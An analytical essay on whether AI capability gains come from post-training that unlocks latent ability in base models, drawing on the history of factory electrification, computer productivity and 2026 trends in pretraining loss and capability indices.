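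Comments on the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano give another reason why specific abilities are hard to foresee. An ability such as arithmetic may improve smoothly with scale, but developers release models in large steps, so a new model can land halfway up the curve. On ARC-AGI, for example, a ten-point gain on the capability index can raise a model's expected score from 25% to 72%. Forecasting that score requires knowing how large the next step will be and where the benchmark's steep section lies, and there is little evidence about the steep section when a benchmark is new.

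People who trust trend lines have a reasonable defence. Moore's law didn't predict which programs computers would run, but people who relied on it were right to expect more surprises of the same size. A smooth loss curve may likewise be a useful sign that progress has not stopped. But it would have been a poor sign between 2023 and 2025, when OpenAI's loss barely changed while its models improved a great deal.

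The features of a training method can be more useful than the loss for predicting which tasks will improve. In early 2025 Epoch AI predicted that reinforcement learning would help most on tasks where the pretraining text contains plenty of relevant information and a program can easily check the answers. It expected mathematics and programming to advance quickly and work such as video editing to lag, because judging an edit is slow and the skill is poorly documented. Its 2026 trend study found that the acceleration was indeed concentrated in mathematics and programming. But Epoch AI made this forecast after o1 had shown that the method worked, and did not derive it from a trend in compute or loss.

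## Late complements in earlier technologies

OpenAI took about a year and a half to get from GPT-4 to o1, a short delay by the standards of earlier technologies. The best-studied example of a longer one is the electric motor. American factories first used motors in the 1880s, but most of the gain in productivity came in the 1920s, after engineers had worked out how to build factories around them.

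### Inventions that need other inventions

In 1995, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined a "general purpose" technology as one that spreads through many industries, keeps improving, and leads its users to make inventions of their own. They wrote that such technologies open up opportunities "rather than offering complete, final solutions" (quoted in David and Wright, *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, 2003). The further inventions that users need before they can realise a technology's value are called complementary innovations. A technology and its complementary innovations make each other more valuable. For example, a faster chip makes it worthwhile to write more ambitious software, which gives people a reason to buy faster chips.

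*A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* turns this idea into a model of economic growth. Each new general purpose technology starts a cycle in which firms first put resources into complements, while output and productivity grow slowly or fall. Growth picks up only when enough complements exist.

### Shafts, belts and motors

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David used the history of the electric dynamo to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories changed as they adopted electric power.

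In a typical steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when only a few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. A breakdown could stop a whole floor.

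Thomas Edison's company began selling electricity from central power stations in the early 1880s. Factories then adopted motors in three steps:

1. **Line shaft drive.** A large motor replaced the steam engine, and the shafts and belts stayed. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms.
2. **Group drive.** From the 1890s, some factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. They could switch off idle groups, and typically used 20% to 25% less coal.
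3. **Unit drive.** Each machine had its own motor, so the shafts disappeared. A few manufacturers did this before 1900, but it became the most common method only after the First World War.

Unit drive was valuable mainly because it let manufacturers move their machines. They could put them in the order of the work, run cranes overhead where the shafts had been, and enlarge one department without stopping the others. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These reports came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings and may overstate the typical gain, but it was clearly much larger than the saving on fuel. Fuel made up between about 0.5% and 3% of the cost of a product, so using 25% less of it lowered the total cost by less than 1%.

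The table shows Devine's figures for American manufacturing, except for the 1889 electric share, which comes from David (2000), *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*.

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 0.5% | 126.8 | 77.5 |
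| 1899 | Under 5% | 146.2 | 69.9 |
| 1909 | 25% | 166.5 | 59.4 |
| 1919 | 53% | 186.6 | 48.9 |
| 1929 | 78% | 321.5 | 74.5 |

Output per hour grew by about 1.3% a year from 1889 to 1919 and by 5.6% a year in the 1920s. At the earlier rate, that decade's gain would have taken about 42 years. The growth rate roughly quadrupled, a sharper change in slope than reasoning models brought to the capability index. Output per unit of capital had been falling for 40 years and then rose by half.

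### Why the gain took four decades

David and Wright argue that replacing factories that still worked was mostly unprofitable before the 1920s, so many firms added electric motors to the factories they had. Devine finds that few manufacturers would write off equipment early, and that power companies had more success with firms that were building new plants. The investment boom of the 1920s gave many firms a reason to build new plants.

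Electricity also had to become cheap and widely available. In 1909 factories generated their own power for 64% of their motor capacity. By 1919 they bought power for 57% of it, because steam turbines and larger networks had made central stations cheaper. By David's figures, the real price of electric power fell by 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, by 6.8% a year over the next decade, and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. State regulation contributed to the change by letting power companies escape control by individual towns and build regional networks.

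Machine makers were slow too, since they had designed their products for belts and pulleys. In 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their products for unit drive, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend. Unit drive was also expensive because it needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive. Each motor had to handle its own machine's peak load, while machines in a group rarely peaked together.

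Even a good method that is spreading quickly takes time to show up in national statistics. Suppose a new method cuts costs by a fraction $c$, and a share $s$ of an industry has adopted it. Average cost is then $1 - cs$, and it falls at the proportional rate

$$\frac{c\,\dot{s}}{1-cs},$$

where $\dot{s}$ is the speed of adoption. If adoption follows a symmetrical S-shaped curve, $\dot{s}$ is highest when half the industry has switched. The denominator is still shrinking at that point, so productivity grows fastest a little later. David notes that the surge of the 1920s fits this pattern, since motors had passed the halfway mark by 1919.

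David and Wright warn against a purely technological explanation of the productivity surge. War and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the real hourly wage in industry was 50% to 70% higher than a decade before. Expensive labour made employers more selective in hiring, and workers stayed longer. This suited electrified plants, which were vulnerable to disruption. On this account, the surge needed both the new factories and the new labour market, and the two had largely separate causes.

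### A fast gain where power was cheap

The main challenge to David's account comes from Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*. They suggest a simpler reason for the delay, that electricity was not yet worth much to most factories. To test this, they compared industries that used a lot of energy with those that used little, both near early hydroelectric plants and farther away.

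Energy-intensive industries within 70 km of a hydroelectric plant were already pulling ahead by 1900. By 1920, the labour productivity of an industry at the 75th percentile of energy use, relative to one at the 25th percentile, had grown 10% more in these areas than elsewhere. The energy-intensive industries there also reorganised within about ten years, using more capital and a wider variety of occupations. When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared only industries, they found the same long lag that earlier researchers had reported.

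A single complement, access to cheap power, was enough to release a good part of electricity's value quickly. The study measures output per worker, so some of the gain reflects extra capital rather than better organisation, and it does not separate group drive from unit drive. Still, it weakens the idea that manufacturers needed a generation to learn how to use electricity.

The evidence from factories is mixed. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, studied individual manufacturers in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Those that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not, but many did not electrify despite the large gains. Damron attributes this partly to finance and infrastructure, which are barriers to adoption rather than missing inventions.

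### Personal computers in the office

The expected productivity gains from office computers took a long time to appear. Computers provided 0.56% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979 and 13.8% in 1990. Yet output per hour grew by only 0.83% a year from 1988 to 1996, about 2.25 points less than in 1950–72. Total factor productivity, which measures output relative to labour and capital together, grew by 0.11% a year. The economist Robert Solow had remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

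David blames part of this on the flexibility of the personal computer. In the 1970s several companies sold dedicated word processors for offices that produced contracts or insurance forms in bulk. Personal computers displaced them in the mid-1980s because they could do more. Staff could make better-looking reports and slides, but the organisation of work hardly changed. A simple business letter came to involve style sheets, file servers, backups and technical support. Many companies used their new computers as terminals for the old mainframe.

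Productivity growth sped up from 1997, so the gain from computers may have come late. Until then, the lack of growth was equally consistent with the view that enthusiasts had oversold computers. David accepted that a new technology's benefits are not guaranteed, because firms can spend years on methods they later abandon.

### The productivity J-curve

Some of the missing gain may be measurement error. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) point out that firms adopting a new technology also spend heavily on training, software and new ways of working. Official statistics count the workers who do this work but miss much of what they produce.

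In a hypothetical firm, 100 workers each make one unit of goods a year. For two years, ten of them redesign the firm's processes instead of making goods. The new processes then add five units a year for five years.

| Years | Workers making goods | Workers redesigning processes | Goods produced | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1–2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 |
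| 3–7 | 100 | 0 | 105 | 1.05 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises to 5% above its starting point, which gives the curve its J shape. In the first two years, the firm's workers produced 90 units of goods and 10 units' worth of better processes. The extra goods in the next five years were the return on that unmeasured investment, a little under 7% a year. If statisticians had counted the processes as an asset, they would have recorded no change in efficiency, even though the output of goods fell and then rose.

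For a whole economy with one kind of new equipment, Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive the gap between true and measured productivity growth:

$$g^*_{TFP}-g_{TFP}=\left(\frac{\lambda}{z}-1\right)\frac{zI}{Y}\,(g_I-g_K)$$

Here $\lambda/z$ is the value a firm gains for each dollar it visibly invests, $zI/Y$ is visible investment as a share of output, and $g_I$ and $g_K$ are the growth rates of visible investment and the capital stock. Suppose each dollar of visible investment comes with two dollars of hidden investment, so that $\lambda/z = 3$, and visible investment is 2% of output. If visible investment grows by 20% a year while capital grows by 5%, official figures understate productivity growth by 2 × 0.02 × 0.15, or 0.6 points a year. If visible investment growth later slows to 2% while capital grows by 7%, the figures overstate productivity growth by 0.2 points a year.

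Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the hidden assets from share prices. If investors value a company at more than its recorded assets, the researchers attribute the excess to hidden investment and the cost of adjusting to new equipment, though overpriced shares would produce the same excess. The published version of *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) uses this method to estimate that the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official figure, after adjusting for hidden assets related to computer hardware and software.

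In the 2018 paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also asked whether AI could explain the slowdown in American growth after 2010. That would have required about $107 billion of hidden investment in 2017, or $2.70 to $4.10 for every dollar that companies visibly spent on AI. They call this "not implausible", but it is only the amount the explanation would require. The early part of a J-curve also looks the same as a technology that will never pay off, so economists cannot use weak productivity figures to tell the two apart until years later.

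### How post-training compares

Post-training resembles these cases in that a small later invention made an existing technology far more useful. The dynamo also depended on a late complement, but of a different kind.

Factory electrification needed power companies, toolmakers, regulators and thousands of factory owners, and none of them could finish the job alone. In AI, one company can plan both pretraining and the work that follows, which removes most of the coordination that delayed electrification. OpenAI, for example, pretrained GPT-3 and produced InstructGPT from it. Outsiders supply some complements, such as prompts and agent software, but developers may build these into the next model. That would explain why an elaborate harness helped Claude 4 Sonnet less than its predecessor.

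Electric motors took 36 years to go from their first use in a factory to supplying half of all power for machinery. InstructGPT came less than two years after GPT-3, and o1 came four months after GPT-4o. The difference looks less extreme when measured from the idea behind the complement, since Christiano first wrote about training on human feedback in 2015.

A factory owner who wanted the full benefit of electricity often had to pay for a new building. For computers, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an earlier study that found up to $11.80 of market value for each dollar of computer capital, which suggests that the complements were worth many times the hardware. Post-training, by contrast, initially used a few percent as much compute as pretraining, although the two have since become comparable for some models. The early post-training figures also omit the research behind the final training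 runs, much as productivity statistics omit hidden investment.

Rearranging a factory's machines changed how people used motors, although the motors also improved. Like a factory layout, prompts and harnesses change only how people use a model, but post-training changes the model itself.

This last difference limits how far the dynamo's history applies to the debate about latent capability. The factory layout of 1925 was new knowledge that engineers had to develop, and it was not already contained in the motors of 1885. The history is good evidence that long delays before a technology becomes useful are normal, but it cannot show whether a base model had an ability all along.

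### From a capable model to a changed workplace

AI has a second lag, between when a model can do a piece of work and when an employer has reorganised around it. The dynamo is a closer match for this lag, because many separate firms have to supply the complements. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a commentary published just after David's death, made this comparison early.

The number of users is a poor measure of this second lag. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, but someone can use it to draft emails without their employer changing any jobs. Motors supplied a quarter of factory power in 1909, before most of the gains came.

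The lag should be shortest at the companies that build the models, which know them well and can change their own work without waiting for a supplier. General Electric was in a similar position with group drive. Its own plant in Schenectady, with 43 motors, was probably the first to use group drive on a large scale, and its salesmen later sold the system to textile mills. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which attributes most of the recent speed-up to AI doing research, is consistent with a short lag, though outsiders can't check it.

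Using the history of electricity to forecast the lag in other technologies is risky. The economist Jack Triplett objected to David's original comparison of computers with electricity because computer prices had fallen far faster than electricity prices, so the timing of one was a poor guide to the other. David replied with an estimate that computer services became 7.9% cheaper a year from 1987 to 1993, close to electricity's 7.0% a year from 1899 to 1948. Triplett thought the computer figure was too low because it left out the software that came with the machines. David answered that ever-larger software used up much of the extra speed.

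David found that computers' share of equipment services grew by 26.4% a year from 1979 to 1997, almost the same as the 26.2% a year at which motors driving individual tools and machines had spread from 1899 to 1914. But he did not claim that computers would follow the same path as the dynamo. He warned that such matches are more likely to be coincidences than signs of a common cause, and that the speed of the change would depend on decisions that firms and governments had yet to make.

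## Whether the stock of latent capability is running out

If post-training mostly brings out ability that pretraining left unused, its gains should shrink as that ability runs out, unless new base models add more. In 2025 that seemed doubtful, since OpenAI's base models had hardly improved in years. In 2026 they began to improve quickly, but capability scores did not start rising faster, and it was unclear why.

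### A stock with two flows

A toy model with invented numbers shows the logic. Let $S$ be the stock of latent capability, in points on a capability index. Each year pretraining adds $p$ points, and post-training turns half of the stock at the start of the year into usable capability:

$$S_{t+1} = S_t + p - 0.5\,S_t$$

Suppose the stock starts at 28 points and post-training adds 14 points of usable capability in the first year, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly gain for reasoning models. What happens to the stock after that depends on pretraining.

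| Points that pretraining adds each year | Usable gain, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Stock after year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no refill) | 14 | 7 | 3.5 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 8 (steady refill) | 14 | 11 | 9.5 | 8.75 | 16.75 |
| 20 (faster refill) | 14 | 17 | 18.5 | 19.25 | 39.25 |

The first year is the same in all three cases, so a developer cannot tell from a burst of progress which case it is in. With a steady refill, the gains fall towards 8 points a year, because post-training cannot keep using more latent capability than pretraining supplies. With the faster refill, both the gains and the unused stock grow.

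A better post-training method would use a larger share of the stock each year, but the extra gain would be temporary. In the steady case, half the stock is used each year and it settles at 16 points. If the share rose to four fifths, the stock would settle at 10 points. Users would gain the extra 6 points, and then gains would return to 8 points a year.

The picture of a stock being used up fails if post-training also creates ability. Suppose reinforcement learning taught a model 6 points' worth of new skills each year. With no refill of the stock, the yearly gains would be 20, 13, 9.5 and 7.75 points, levelling off at 6 instead of zero. Progress would slow as the stock ran out but would not stop, and an outsider could easily mistake the new skills for a steady refill.

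The stock also has no fixed size, because latent capability depends on how it is elicited. A new way of using a finished model enlarges the stock without any training. The two flows are not separate either, because developers now put text written by post-trained models into the pretraining data of later models.

### The catch-up argument

Reinforcement learning for reasoning began at such a small scale that developers could expand it at almost no cost. Dario Amodei's January 2025 essay placed it early on its scaling curve. The table, which sets pretraining compute at 100 units, shows why that stage had to end.

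| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Increase on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | – |
| 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

If reinforcement learning compute grew tenfold every four months, the pace Epoch AI cites, it would rise from 1% of pretraining compute to parity in eight months. After that, it could grow little faster than the whole training budget. Epoch AI puts the growth of the largest training runs at fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, compared with three orders of magnitude a year during the catch-up. If each tenfold increase adds about as much to scores as the last one, as OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 suggest, progress from scaling reinforcement learning would slow by about three quarters.

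In September 2025, Epoch AI roughly estimated that reasoning training let a model with $20 million of pretraining match one with $200 million, with $2 million spent on post-training in each case. This gave OpenAI good reason to build GPT-5 on a smaller model than GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI thought post-training could not keep growing that fast for much more than a year. It expected developers to go back to increasing total training compute, and it expected GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5 did.

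Some commentators on AI forums went further that year. They suggested that growth in METR's time horizon had sped up because reinforcement learning was catching up with pretraining, and that it would return to its old rate once reinforcement learning had caught up. This would leave the horizon less than a year ahead of its earlier trend.

Post-training compute seems to have caught up with pretraining compute. SemiAnalysis estimates that in late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI use about eight times as much compute for post-training and reinforcement learning as for pretraining, although this covers all of the two companies' work and not only final training runs. The slowdown expected to follow did not arrive on schedule, as the best score on Epoch AI's index rose about as fast between October 2025 and September 2026 as it had in the previous year.

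The time horizon has also grown more than the forum argument implied. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold in METR's original estimate. At the faster pace, the horizon gains about 11 months on the old trend each year, so growth in 2024 and 2025 put it nearly two years ahead.

This does not refute the catch-up argument, because OpenAI's revival of pretraining in early 2026 may have made up for smaller gains from scaling reinforcement learning. That would fit Epoch AI's forecast. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to big bets on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. It gives no compute figure, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6 took more compute than GPT-4.5.

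nostalgebraist, who traces the separate speed-ups at OpenAI and Anthropic to large-scale reinforcement learning, sees a one-time change in slope instead of a one-time gain in level. Each company's rate was about constant before and after its break. If reasoning training had caused one speed-up and AI-assisted research a second, the thread argues, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as in the original trend, and they are not.

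According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR leans towards AI-assisted research as the cause of Anthropic's speed-up but cited no decisive evidence. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. The cause affects how long the gains might last. If Anthropic sped up because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI, its easy gains may also end later, whereas if AI is doing more of the research, both pretraining and post-training could keep speeding up.

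### Pretraining speeds up

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models. The loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI's models improve as much in about seven months as they did in the previous four years. The ratio depends on the fit, and METR gives a range of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

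The fall in loss is large compared with any earlier fall in the series. o3 had a loss of 0.902, GPT-6.2 Astra has 0.761, and an unreleased OpenAI model from November has 0.732. METR left the unreleased model out of its fit, so the speed-up does not depend on it.

In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous forum post, gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, the code name for a model from around March 2026, in similar terms. OpenAI also had far more compute by then than its last successful pretraining run had used. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have been enough time for one or more larger runs, which outsiders usually estimate take three to four months.

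On this account, the refill also came from delayed use of existing research. OpenAI had a backlog of pretraining improvements, as it had earlier had a backlog of post-training ones, and the fast progress should end when the backlog runs out. But at the old rate, the fall from 0.902 to 0.761 would have taken more than six years, so two years of delayed research explain it only if the old rate was far below normal. That is what gw's account implies, but a developer that had kept scaling steadily would be a better guide to the normal rate.

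Anthropic comes closest to such a comparison. 凤凰网 lists Anthropic's 2026 models with their pretraining loss and their scores on AECI, the company's version of the capability index. Only the changes in loss are comparable with OpenAI's.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | 0.250 | – |
| Fable 5 | June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | 0.248 | 174.6 |
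| Unreleased model | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | By November | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

From Claude 1 in March 2023 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year. From April to the unreleased November model, it fell by about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast. But this compares models at release with models still inside the company, which probably exaggerates the change. Among released models, loss fell by 0.013 from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, in at most seven months. That is at least 0.022 a year, which could be no faster than before.

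Techkoll reports that METR also finds Anthropic's speed-up less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This favours gw's explanation, because a general advance in pretraining methods would probably have given Anthropic a speed-up closer to OpenAI's sevenfold one.

### Where the refill comes from

If replenishing latent capability required ever larger training runs, it would be expensive and easy to forecast. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which suggests that ever larger runs aren't necessary. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that Anthropic confirmed this figure includes post-training. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov stresses the word "most", since Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 could all have exceeded the figure. Anthropic's statement therefore doesn't settle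 how much compute the strongest models needed.

According to 凤凰网's summary, Kaplan makes a bolder prediction that as AI makes research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it did nothing to slow its research. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

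Much of the new latent capability must then come from better methods and data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effects of the two. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public training recipe (the network design and training settings) and a public text collection, and trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss, which would have favoured models whose training text resembled the test text.

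Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44 over six years, nearly halving the required compute every year. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The 2025 collection drew on the whole web, with a trained classifier picking out text likely to improve a model.

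Patel and Han trained with at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, and warn against extending the result to frontier models. A small model has little capacity and suffers from bad text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Much of the work on recipes also went into making very large runs possible, which a test on small models does not capture.

If the result holds at larger scale, the supply of good text will limit further progress. The web grows slowly and developers can filter it only so far, so continued progress would depend on synthetic data, which Patel and Han did not test. They see no particular reason to expect a stall, and they point out that automated researchers could speed up this kind of work by testing many data mixtures. Raschka, who thinks pretraining never plateaued, also expects some of the gains to come from unglamorous choices such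 as how much code to include.

### Faster loss, steady index

In the toy model, usable capability should grow more each year if the stock of latent capability refills faster. But neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's capability index, the MCI, shows a break when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 imply a rate of 10 AECI points for each 0.028 fall in loss. At that rate, GPT-6.2 Astra's base model should score about 178 after ordinary chat training. GPT-6.2 Astra actually scores 176.4 with all its reasoning training. Reasoning training added 15.5 points to GPT-4o's base model but, by this crude estimate, nothing to GPT-6.2 Astra's. One pair of models is a weak basis for a rate, but the missing gain needs some explanation.

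Unused ability may be building up at OpenAI, where pretraining may be improving faster than post-training can keep up with, as in the last row of the toy model. If so, scores should rise quickly for some time even if pretraining stopped. Anthropic's table gives weak evidence of a similar buildup. Its unreleased August model and the later Fable 5.2 have nearly the same loss, but Fable 5.2 scores 3.6 points higher. That difference is close to the index's margin of error, and ordinary progress in post-training could also explain it.

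In a note of 5 December, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich propose another explanation. According to Techkoll, they suggest that models also differ in how effectively they use many output tokens. Improvements in this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes, and OpenAI's models have differed over time in their balance between this skill and loss. Suppose the index gains 14 points a year, with 12 coming from longer and better reasoning and 2 from the base model in 2025, and the reverse in 2026. The loss curve would bend sharply while the index kept rising at the same rate.

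METR describes such notes as unfinished work with less review than its reports. OpenAI's observations give the idea some support. 凤凰网 reports that as loss falls, OpenAI's models can do a wider range of tasks without a chain of thought. *GPT-6 Astra* links the model's less readable reasoning partly to its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, the model succeeded 42.4% of the time, compared with 30.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer output tokens. Some of the better base model's value may therefore appear as shorter answers, which an index that allows answers of any length does not reward.

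Tests that forbid written reasoning should show a break if METR's researchers are right. Redwood Research's study of such tests cannot settle this, because the latest model it tested was GPT-5.5. Mowshowitz estimates that GPT-5.5's pretraining loss is close to GPT-4.5's and well above GPT-6.2's.

Loss may also be a poor guide. Ord objects that training on more code makes a model look better than it is on a test made of code. This could explain part of the mismatch, though probably not all of it. Kaplan opposes using loss as a limit but still calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

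The indices have weaknesses of their own. The launch results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol show how unevenly a new model can improve:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (score) | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| GPQA Diamond, postgraduate science questions (%) | 94.6 | 96.0 |
| LifeSciBench, life sciences (%) | 59.9 | 60.3 |
| DeepSWE, software engineering (%) | 72.7 | 74.1 |
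| Terminal-Bench Science (%) | 22.4 | 64.6 |
| SRE-Bench, working out what a compiled program does (%) | 55.9 | 88.0 |

A general index run by another company moved by 0.3 points, while some individual scores rose by more than 30. Scores on old tests such as GPQA Diamond are already near the maximum, so they cannot rise much. OpenAI chose which results to publish, so the rises are not typical of all work, but they show that a nearly flat average can hide large gains on some tasks.

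Anthropic's own index does appear to have risen faster, just as its loss fell faster. The index rose 29.4 points in the 16 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5 (22 a year), then 16.4 points in the next five months to the unreleased November model (39 a year). The second rate again mixes released and unreleased models. METR also dates the acceleration in AECI to October 2025, months before loss began falling faster, so better base models can't have started it.

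A developer could give an old and a new base model identical post-training, then continue post-training the new one and see whether the gap between them widens. This would show whether the stock of latent capability is growing or the measure of it is misleading. OpenAI and Anthropic both have the models for this test, but neither has published such a result.

### More compute than in training

A developer can also get more from a model without changing its weights, by giving it more compute at test time. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), an essay in the newsletter of the research group Forethought, distinguishes two cases. Some models improve with more compute only up to the largest amount per task that they used in training. Others keep improving beyond that amount, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation.

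Suppose reinforcement learning limited a model to 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task. Without compute extrapolation, allowing it a million tokens later would not help. Tillman thinks the earliest reasoning models, such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, lacked compute extrapolation, and that developers only began to achieve it in the year before November 2026, perhaps only in some fields.

A few unusually long training tasks could distort a definition based on the maximum, since a model learns little from a single task. Tillman therefore sets the limit $N$ so that 99% of all training compute goes to tasks that use no more than $N$ each. Two numbers then describe how well a method extrapolates. The ceiling is the multiple of $N$ at which the score stops rising. The slope is the value of $p$ that makes

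$$\text{score}(x) = f(N) + p\,\big[f(x) - f(N)\big]$$

where $x$ is the compute spent on a task and $f$ is the curve that fits scores below $N$. As an example, take a model that scores 50% at $N$ and gains 10 points for each tenfold increase below it. Continuing the curve to 100 times $N$ gives 70%. If the model actually scores 60% there, the slope is 0.5. A slope of 0 means that the extra compute is useless, and a slope of 1 means that it helps as much as before.

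Tillman expects the highest ceilings in fields where a model can recognise small steps forward, such as mathematics and hacking. A model that cannot tell whether its latest draft is better than the previous one gains little from writing many drafts. He also expects ceilings to rise as developers improve how models manage long contexts and how groups of agents divide work. OpenAI shipped one such change with GPT-6 Astra, which can keep searchable notes instead of relying on repeated summaries when a long session overflows its context window.

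In the toy model, the stock therefore depends on the token budget. A developer may exhaust what a model can do at 100,000 tokens and find more at ten million. Price limits how much of that extra capability is usable. At GPT-6 Astra's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, 100,000 tokens cost $5 and ten million cost $500, so only valuable problems justify the longer attempt. The dependence on budget also complicates safety testing, because an evaluator who stops at the training budget may miss dangerous abilities that a user with more money could bring out.

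Tillman's claims about particular models are partly inference, since outsiders don't know how much compute developers spent on each training task.

### Are existing base models enough?

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, believes the remaining stock may be very large. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) considers what would happen if developers agreed not to train base models with a lower loss. They find it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that outdoes human researchers at developing AI. That AI could then probably build smarter ones despite the limit. They present this as a judgement and say it is unclear to what extent further progress in post-training depends on better base models.

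The main evidence for their view is how much one base model has improved after pretraining. If SemiAnalysis is right that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o's base model, OpenAI got well over 20 index points from it in about 18 months. OpenAI's base models of late 2026 predict code far better than GPT-4o's did. Kaplan's objection to a limit on loss rests on a similar belief. He expects that developers under such a limit would combine smaller base models with very heavy reinforcement learning, and might move next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit would not apply.

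Pachocki disagrees and credits most progress to better predictors, not to the methods applied afterwards. If he is right, post-training on a fixed base model should give diminishing returns. Zeng and colleagues' small-model experiments fit his view, because the same recipe that helped stronger base models left weak ones unable to solve competition problems. But those models were weak by the standards of 2025, so their failure does not show where the limit is for a base model like GPT-6.2's.

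*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki also expects more than steady improvement in pretraining. He thinks a similar burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. That would quickly refill the stock of latent capability again, and gw's backlog could not explain it.

Larsen and colleagues point out that if developers stop training better base models but continue their research, they accumulate a different stock, made up of improvements that no model yet uses. A company that left the agreement, or a rival that stole the methods, could apply them all at once and return to something near the original trend. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit because it gives people more time, and it would do harm overall only if the later surge outweighed the benefit of the delay. They would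 prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well.
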